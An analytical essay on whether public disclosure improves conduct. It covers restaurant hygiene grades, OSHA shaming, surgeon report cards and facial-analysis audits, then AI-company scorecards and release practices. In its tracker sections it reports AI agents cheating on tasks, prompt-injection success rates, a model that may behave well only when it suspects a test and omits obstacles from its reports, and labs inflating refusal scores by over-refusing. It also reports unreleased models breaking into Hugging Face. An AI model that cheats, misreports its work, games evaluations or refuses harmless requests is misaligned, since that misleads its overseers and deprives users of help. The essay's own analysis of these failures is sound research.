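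The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results on grade cards. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this change to test whether information alone makes sellers improve. They matched inspections to confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants and found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B.

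Higher scores might mean that kitchens were cleaner, or that inspectors had become more lenient now that a bad grade could ruin a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence, and reported that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

The basic calculation compares changes over time. Let F be the average number of admissions for foodborne illness and D the number for other digestive disorders, both on a logarithmic scale. The effect of grading is then

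(change in F in Los Angeles − change in F in the rest of California) − (change in D in Los Angeles − change in D in the rest of California)

Subtracting the figure for the rest of California removes statewide effects, and subtracting D removes anything in Los Angeles that affected digestive illness generally. The result is valid only if, after subtracting D, foodborne illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same path as in the rest of California.

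Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it would not have. They had wanted to use hospital admissions in a randomized trial of restaurant grading around Seattle, but calculated that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect there. They extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 to find out why Los Angeles had been different.

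The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state several years before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation on other southern counties as if they had also introduced grades in 1998. They had not, but the calculation produced nearly the same "effect". When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California and corrected the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

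Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stood by their conclusion but narrowed it. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. This pattern would make sense if restaurants in neighboring counties had also cleaned up because of the Los Angeles grades, but it would make equal sense if the grades had done nothing and the outbreak had ended.

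Neither side disputes that customers responded to the grades, and Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital evidence, it is much harder to rule out that inspectors graded leniently. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

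This matters because officials relied on the health effect. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grading since the 2003 study, and in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, somebody cited the fall in illness as a reason for grading.

In San Francisco, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review website Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced it by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. The effect of a score evidently depends on how and where customers see it, as well as on whether it is public.

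Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant inspection grades voluntary in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. If customers always took a missing grade as bad news, nearly every restaurant with a decent grade would have posted it. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as theory predicts, but the very best A restaurants posted less often than weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were confident enough of their reputations to do without a grade.

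### Naming one employer to warn the rest

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, about $40,000 in most regions. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what happened afterwards around employers on either side of that cutoff. The comparison is useful because an employer fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release.

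After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other employers improved too. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of the named one, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve what one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers mainly feared how their own workers would react.

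This is the strongest evidence here that exposure can change conduct, since it has a credible comparison group and measures injuries, which matter in themselves. It also shows why unexposed companies, including AI labs, can make a poor baseline, because the named employer's neighbors changed their conduct too.

### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual hospitals' and surgeons' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a doctor examining a patient can see risks that the formula misses. A surgeon could therefore improve his published record either by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

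Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Eighty have a 2% risk of death, and 20 have a 10% risk that the formula doesn't capture. If the surgeon refuses the 20 high-risk patients, his average death rate falls from 3.6% to 2% without any change in skill.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite used records of elderly patients across the country to check whether surgeons were avoiding sicker patients. A hospital can decide who gets surgery but has much less control over who has a heart attack. If surgery patients become healthier while heart attack patients do not, surgeons are probably being more selective. The two states with report cards showed this pattern when compared with states that had none.

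Report cards had one benefit, better matching of patients to hospitals, but overall they led to higher spending and worse health, especially among the sickest patients. Ho and colleagues cite the study, by Dranove and his co-authors, as evidence that disclosure can reduce social welfare. Its conclusion covers only the short run, and hospitals may have learned to use the information better later. Anyone who judged the policy by the published death rates alone would have missed the harm, because those rates excluded patients whom surgeons turned away.

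### Which conditions a model release meets

Exposure worked best when someone outside the company could find the fault. OSHA and INPO sent inspectors, and outside researchers found many of the software flaws. Chemical companies, however, assessed themselves and showed no benefit from the program.

A model release meets this condition only in part. Once a model is public, outsiders can measure faults that appear in ordinary use, as researchers did with commercial facial-analysis software in 2018. Before release, the process looks more like Responsible Care, because a lab tests its model against its own policy and a senior executive approves the result. The evaluators OpenAI let into its offices in November 2026 are closer to INPO's inspectors, but the company invited them and keeps some control over what they publish.

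Exposure also works only when faults are frequent enough to count. Foodborne illness put only a few people per 100,000 in hospital. Ho and colleagues explained in an earlier version of their study that a small number of outbreaks caused the vast majority of those cases. A short run of data could therefore easily make a useless policy look successful. King and Lenox studied emissions partly because chemical accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company.

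AI disasters would be rarer still. Suppose a careless lab has a 1% chance of causing one with each release, and a careful lab has a 0.1% chance. After ten releases, the careless lab would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careful lab about a 99% chance. An outsider who looked only at their records usually couldn't tell which lab was careful.

The nuclear industry avoided this problem by having INPO rate the daily running of plants instead of waiting for meltdowns. AI labs have comparable evidence that a scorecard could use, such as how often a model exceeds its authorized tasks or misreports its work. But it is unclear how well those faults predict whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, and a poor measure might do harm by rewarding labs for improving the wrong thing.

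Labs could also game their test results, because they choose many of their own tests and decide how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. This gives them some of the freedom that surgeons have to choose their patients. A lab might improve its score for refusing dangerous requests by making the model refuse harmless ones too, and the score would not count the people who went without help. Having outsiders choose the tests would limit this, as would keeping some tests secret until after the release.

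For scrutiny to work, somebody must also be able to punish the company. Diners avoided restaurants with bad grades because they might have become ill, and OSHA's press releases seem to have worked through employees who were in danger themselves. A lab's customers have less reason to punish it for endangering strangers. Its employees may put more pressure on it, because frontier labs compete for a small number of skilled people, many of whom care about safety and can easily find another job. Regulators have less power over a model release than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over a reactor, but California can now penalize a lab that breaks its published framework.

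Having few sellers can either weaken or strengthen standards. INPO had few members, and each could easily see what the others were doing and had a lot to lose from a single accident. Frontier labs are in much the same position. In a larger group, it is easier to leave the effort to others. Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, gives the example of Jin and Leslie's finding that franchised restaurants tended to be dirtier than company-owned ones in the same chain, apparently because they relied on the brand's reputation.

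But regulation spared nuclear operators much of the competition that labs face. An operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not have to worry about permanently losing customers to a rival, while a lab that delays a model might. Customers who want to leave a careless lab also have few alternatives, and if the leading labs all have similar faults, customers cannot punish those faults by switching.

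## Public audits and scorecards of AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders have published audits of AI products since 2018 and have scored the companies themselves since 2023. Usually no one can tell what a company would have done without the publicity. An audit of facial-analysis software comes closest to a controlled test, because researchers later retested the companies it had named and also tested two it had not.

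### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran an audit called Gender Shades, which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program was called Face++, sold them to software developers. The usual test photographs included few dark-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from portraits of members of parliament, with dark and light skin in nearly equal numbers.

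WGBH News' *Addressing gender and racial bias in facial recognition technology* (2018) reported that facial recognition programs from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM were 99% accurate for light-skinned men. For dark-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and close to 35% at IBM.

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a draft of their results that named none of them, and in February 2018 they published the results with the names. Security researchers disclose software flaws in much the same way. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the draft went out, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

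In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three products again on the same photographs. They also tested Amazon's product and one from Kairos, a small company. These are the error rates, in percent:

| Company | Dark-skinned women, 2017 | Dark-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
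| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |

The three companies named in Gender Shades had changed their products, so this is evidence about what companies do as well as what they publish. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so it is hard to argue that the audit was irrelevant. Megvii made the largest improvement, though it said less about the audit than the other two did, at least in English.

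The effect of being named can be measured by subtracting the change in error at the unnamed companies from the change at the named ones, the same kind of comparison used for the Los Angeles restaurant grades. Raji and Buolamwini could calculate only the change at the named companies, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for dark-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have improved by about as much as Microsoft without being named, and naming would seem to have made little difference. If the rate had already been 31%, as it was in the August 2018 retest, naming would seem to have had a large effect. The retest is consistent with both possibilities. It does show that the industry as a whole hadn't solved the problem by then, since Amazon was still selling a product about as inaccurate for dark-skinned women as IBM's had been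 a year earlier.

The researchers also chose Amazon and Kairos deliberately, Amazon because it promoted its software to police and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos had therefore read the study and may have started to improve because of it, as workplaces near an employer that OSHA had named did. If so, comparing Kairos with the named companies would understate the audit's effect.

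A company could have improved its results by tuning its product to official portraits of politicians, without helping other dark-skinned women much. The companies never received the test photographs, but the paper described the set well enough for anyone to rebuild it, and IBM did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task: confirming that two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Because the task was different, this doesn't show that the companies' fixes were superficial, but much of the industry evidently still had a closely related fault.

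A company can report much better results when it tests its own product. On a test set it had rebuilt, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for dark-skinned women, whereas the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, which probably excluded most of the hard cases.

Gender Shades also had advantages that an audit of a frontier model would lack. Anyone with a developer account could measure the fault. The fix, largely better training data, made the products more accurate overall, so the companies benefited commercially. The products were already on sale, so nobody had to delay a launch. Like the software patching studies, the audit is therefore better evidence of how scrutiny affects repairs than of how it affects testing before release.

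Part of the pressure may have come from rivals. The researchers deliberately named several competitors at once, expecting that if one reacted, the others would feel they had to follow. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same audit on one company at a time.

The follow-up named Amazon in January 2019. Amazon paused police use of its software in June 2020, during the protests for racial equality, when IBM and Microsoft also restricted sales to the police. The protests explain the timing much better than the audit does. But the audit contributed indirectly, because campaigners and a group of Amazon shareholders had been citing Gender Shades in letters asking companies to stop such sales.

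### Scoring companies on what they disclose

A group of university researchers began scoring AI companies on transparency in October 2023. In their Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company can earn a point on each of 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used for training and whether outside parties evaluated the model's risks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the third edition and look back on the other two:

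| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents | Original |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies | Original |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six | Rewritten |

Read quickly, the averages suggest that companies opened up and then closed again. Some of that happened, but the method changed both times.

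In 2024 the researchers kept the indicators but changed how they collected the information. They asked each company for a report, which could include facts it had never published. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. Since the average score rose by 21 points, these disclosures could account for most of the rise. A few points were easy to earn, such as those for companies that clarified they had used no human labor to create training data. Other disclosures were more substantial. For example, several companies revealed for the first time how much computation had gone into their main models.

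The companies' reports are the clearest effect of scrutiny on disclosure in the record of AI scorecards, because the companies wrote them for the index. It is less clear that publicity prompted them. The 2023 scores had embarrassed some companies, but the researchers had also asked the companies for information for the first time. The reports mostly described things the companies had already done.

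The 2025 average is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding questions on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which came joint last with 14 points. They gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

New entrants can't explain the whole fall in the average score, because companies that had taken part in 2024 also lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Missing reports may explain some of Mistral's loss but not Meta's, since Meta lost half its score and was not among the six companies with missing reports. The rest of the fall may reflect harder new indicators, a real decline in openness, or both.

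At least some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Measuring how common this was would require scoring the companies' 2025 disclosures on the old indicators. Until that is done, the companies' ranking is a safer guide than their average score, because a harder test tends to lower every score. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

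A more basic limit is that the index covers only disclosure, so a lab that released a dangerous model could score very well if it documented every step of the decision.

### Why the big companies ended up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

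If this is right, a scorecard can get the worst companies to reach a respectable standard but gives the others no reason to improve further. This pattern also fits what the economic models predict when customers barely notice quality above an acceptable minimum.

The history of the index offers some support for the idea that low-scoring companies have more incentive to improve than high-scoring ones. AI21 Labs and Amazon scored well below average in 2023 and have since risen, AI21 from 25 points to 66, while Meta and OpenAI started near the top and fell. But extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement for purely statistical reasons, and six companies are too few to distinguish this effect from a response to incentives.

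Other facts fit less well with the idea that a shared pressure explains the middle group. DeepSeek and Alibaba also fell in that group, although neither belongs to the Forum or sent in a report, so a company can apparently land there without trying. xAI, a well-known company, came last and apparently did not mind enough to send in a report. Wan and colleagues also write that the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures acting on them all.

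A simpler possibility is that the big companies have similar things to hide. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Any leading developer has trade secrets in these areas, and training data has also led to copyright lawsuits. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. If so, the leading labs would score in the middle even if they ignored the rankings.

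One could tell these explanations apart by watching how a large company responds to a low rank. If fear of ranking low matters, Meta should disclose more in the next edition than companies that stayed in the middle of the ranking, starting with whatever is easiest to disclose.

### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks a broader question in its AI Safety Index: how responsibly does each company develop and release its models? The index began in December 2024 and has appeared four times. These are the overall grades:

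| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

According to the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven outside experts then grades each company in each area against an absolute standard. Each panelist decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the published score is the average of their grades. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panelists agreed.

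The evidence comes from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, so much of it is the companies' own account. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records, citing Anthropic's website, that outside testers use the company's models under settings that prevent Anthropic from storing what they type. The settings matter because a developer that could read the tests could train on them. The Institute noted that the practice had not changed since its previous edition, so here the index documented something Anthropic was already doing rather than an effect of the grade.

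Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. If one of the seven panelists had graded it one step higher throughout, it would probably have kept its C+. In the same edition, despite its lower overall grade, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, the area closest to a release standard, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

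Companies lower in the ranking moved more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by a more detailed safety framework, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Changes in the method may again explain some of the movement between editions. Staff kept 35 indicators and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models. A company could lose marks on both new indicators without having changed its practices since the previous edition.

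Companies can also raise their scores in ways that have little to do with safety. In 2026, five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company describe good practices it has never published, and the index counts participation itself as an indicator. In Wan and colleagues' index, companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher.

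Mistral, which was new to the index and did not answer the questionnaire, came last with 0.33 out of a possible 4.3. It has fair grounds for complaint, because the indicators include participation, the company's stance on safety regulation, and support for an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Mistral's leaders have played down extreme risks from AI, and the panel marked the company down for having no strategy to deal with them. Someone who shares the leaders' view would see this as a grade for opinions, but opinions and the unanswered questionnaire don't explain the whole score. The panel also criticised Mistral's weak performance on safety benchmarks, and the company has not published a full safety framework.

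The panel sometimes judged companies' behaviour as well as their documents. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. A checklist of published policies would have given Meta credit for the policy.

### Has a lab changed something because of its grade?

The July 2026 edition lists several improvements. Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta's new framework describes in more detail how it identifies risks. Both are changes in commitments. Both labs also faced approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, which the institute mentions. Those deadlines were sufficient reason to rewrite their frameworks, whatever grade they expected.

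But the leading labs also weakened their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous, an issue the panel cares about a great deal. Anthropic did so and kept both its C+ and the highest grade for its safety framework. A lab that reads the grades closely could reasonably conclude that it can weaken its own promise without being marked down, as long as its rivals do the same.

OpenAI offers a more promising case. In July 2026 the panel recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal deployment before employees start using a model widely. By November OpenAI was describing a safety review at exactly that point. But July was also when the public learned that OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, and that incident probably showed the company the danger of unreleased models without any help from the index. At most, the panel deserves credit for recommending the right remedy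 before most people knew of the problem, as the index had finished collecting evidence on 3 June.

Another of the panel's recommendations, that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, would be a better test of the index's influence. The break-in did not point to that change in particular, and OpenAI's leaders would have to give up some power to make it. If OpenAI adopted it, there would be a strong case for giving the index some of the credit, especially if internal messages or departing staff confirmed that the grade had come up in the discussion.

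The institute could also test the effect of publicity with an experiment. Its panel could agree on 40 specific criticisms, publish 20 chosen at random, and keep the other 20 sealed until the next edition. If labs fixed 8 of the published faults and 3 of the sealed ones, publicity would plausibly account for about 5 of the fixes. This would withhold safety advice for half a year, but the institute could send the sealed criticisms to the labs privately. The experiment would then measure what publicity adds to private advice, which is closer to what anyone running a scorecard wants to know.

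No case yet clearly shows a lab changing its conduct because of the index. That isn't strong evidence that the index has no effect, since a lab's staff may use a bad grade to win an argument that outsiders never hear about.

### Testing the models instead

A customer can't tell from a company's policy grade whether a particular model is safe. Two new trackers launched in December 2026 to test the models directly.

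Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 criteria. One criterion is how often an AI agent cheats, meaning it finds a way to score well without doing the assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results from 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

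Another criterion is how often an attacker can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best among the models Fakti.bg lists, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with openly downloadable weights generally did worst.

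A company-wide grade would hide these results. Google DeepMind has the third-best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, yet Google released a model that cheated in most of its test runs. Either the company didn't test for this kind of cheating before the release, or it knew and released the model anyway. In both cases, its release standard allowed the release. These test results are more direct evidence about a release standard than any policy document, although they cover only the faults that Gray Swan chose to test.

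Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for buyers, introduced a narrower measure, the Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index tests whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether the model still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its refusals.

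Because the index also counts answers to harmless requests, a lab can't top it with a model that refuses everything. But the index gives refusals more weight than helpful answers, so labs still have some incentive to make models refuse too much. In an invented example, refusals count for 70% of a weighted average, and a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. If the lab adds a crude filter that blocks certain words, the model might refuse 98% of the harmful requests in the test but answer only 75% of the harmless ones. Its score would rise to 91.1, although anyone determined to misuse it could avoid those words. The test with common tricks should catch some of this, but only for tricks that Artificial Analysis includes.

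A lab could also train its model on the test. Four of the five components are public, and related material will end up in training data even if nobody intends it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders have little means of checking.

Nvidia and Microsoft developed the list of risks behind the index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia also distributes tools that use the same definitions to find a model's weaknesses and train them away. These tools help developers fix real faults, but they also make it easy to fix only what the index measures. Nvidia makes its own models, so it helped define the risks that buyers will use to judge its rivals.

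Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everybody condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context, and postponed deception and malicious use of tools to a later version. A model could therefore top the ranking while misreporting its work to users. The company tests closed models through their makers' own services, with any filters the maker has added, and runs open models on its own machines without such filters. This reflects what a determined user could do with each, but a closed model's score measures the model and its filters together, so it does not show how the model would behave if someone stole the weights and ran them without the filters.

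Gray Swan's cheating test is harder to game with a filter, because it looks at what an agent does over the course of a task. Its weakness is that a model may notice it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs of this awareness than in the previous model. Astra also had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, which could mean that it cheats less or that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. A lab could produce the second kind of model by accident if it trained on scenarios that look like tests. Astra's greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports is another reason to doubt that it cheats less.

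Whitehead reports that Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a race to the top, in which one lab's better safety record pushes its rivals to match it. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are relevant because an OpenAI model ranks first for cheating, though nothing suggests that they affected the result.

A race of this kind can start only if a bad score hurts a lab. A high cheating rate is more likely to hurt a lab than a poor refusal score, because customers pay for work that the agent falsely reported as done.

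Both trackers are only days old, so no lab has had time to respond to them. One advantage they have over Gender Shades is that every ranked model now has a first measurement to compare with a later one. If Gray Swan keeps some of its scenarios secret and the next versions of Grok and Gemini Flash cheat less on those as well, it will be hard to attribute the improvement to training on the test. If they improve only on the scenarios their makers have seen, the labs will have learned to pass the test.

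## How release practices spread from lab to lab, 2019 to 2024

A lab can raise its rivals' release standards by setting an example, or lower them by launching a product they feel they must match. OpenAI tried to set an example in 2019, when it held back its text generator GPT-2. In 2022 it launched ChatGPT, and Google loosened its standards to catch up. Many labs later adopted similar safety frameworks, only partly because of competition.

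### GPT-2 as an example to others

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would serve as a case study for other developers. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

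OpenAI released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November. It called this a staged release and used the months in between to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the models.

Some developers also limited what they released. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released only a version about as big as those already public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But students at Brown University published their copy, partly to prove that outsiders could make one.

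By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. The company concluded in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that coordination was "difficult, but possible". This restraint applied only to publication, as Nvidia had already trained a model more than five times as large as the full GPT-2.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. By then other developers had released larger models, so withholding it no longer kept much out of anyone's reach. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company kept to its schedule to give others a complete test case, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

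Leahy's reversal is the clearest case of one developer's caution changing what another did, and Leahy was persuaded without any threat of punishment. There was also little money to be made from text generators in 2019, so waiting meant giving up little revenue.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines how developers released their models from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 before moving to Hugging Face. After GPT-2, developers limited access more often, especially large companies with powerful models. Groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and the community of a thousand researchers behind the BLOOM model, kept publishing everything.

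A company that keeps a model on its own servers can charge for access and keep rivals from copying it. Companies would have had these reasons to limit access even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full on the first day, so GPT-2 may not explain the trend. Limited access is also weak evidence of how thoroughly a company has tested a model.

### What ChatGPT did to its rivals

Fear of embarrassment had made the largest companies cautious. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users provoked it into racist posts. In November 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a tool for summarizing research, after three days of criticism. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that another Meta chatbot had been boring "because it was made safe". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), some Google staff complained that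 the company never released its best technology for fear of bad publicity.

According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about what would follow if the company released it. Anthropic kept Claude private until March 2023.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. At a Google staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. That same month, Google's leaders declared a "code red".

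Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. In December, its head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told colleagues that a score of 80% or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough instead of 99%, but that a product still needed 100% on child safety.

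Google then asked employees to test its chatbot, Bard. One called it a "pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal request not to launch it. In March 2023 members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they judged Bard unready. People familiar with the matter said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards.

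This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's release lowered a standard, because a manager named both the old figure and the new one. The evidence is limited because Gennai was making a suggestion in a meeting, and some employees thought that Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Google had few other reasons to relax its requirements that month, and its leaders described the emergency as competitive.

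In the rule for delaying a release, ChatGPT raised C, the cost of waiting, because Google now risked losing its search business. It may also have lowered R, the damage from an exposed fault. The public had forgiven OpenAI's errors, and Google's leaders thought it would forgive theirs if they called new products "experiments". Child safety, the requirement that Gennai left alone, was probably the only one where they thought the public would not forgive a failure.

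Microsoft was trying to get ahead with OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT may have strengthened the pressure to release products but didn't start it. In October 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to roughly seven people, from about 30 at its peak. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a vice president told the remaining staff, after that reorganization, that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023, soon after releasing a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bing's safeguards had failed to stop it from behaving like a "toxic creep", in the words of Fortune's *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023).

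### The first safety frameworks

In 2023 METR proposed that labs decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and publish the policy. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024.

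Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, as well as similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

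METR checked each framework for nine elements. These included danger thresholds, protection against theft of the model, safeguards on release, conditions for halting, and rules on who oversees the process. The table covers eight of the 12 companies:

| Company | First framework | Elements missing in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | None |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | None |
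| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | When and how often to test |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Conditions for halting development |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | Conditions for halting release or development, methods for finding a model's full abilities, oversight |
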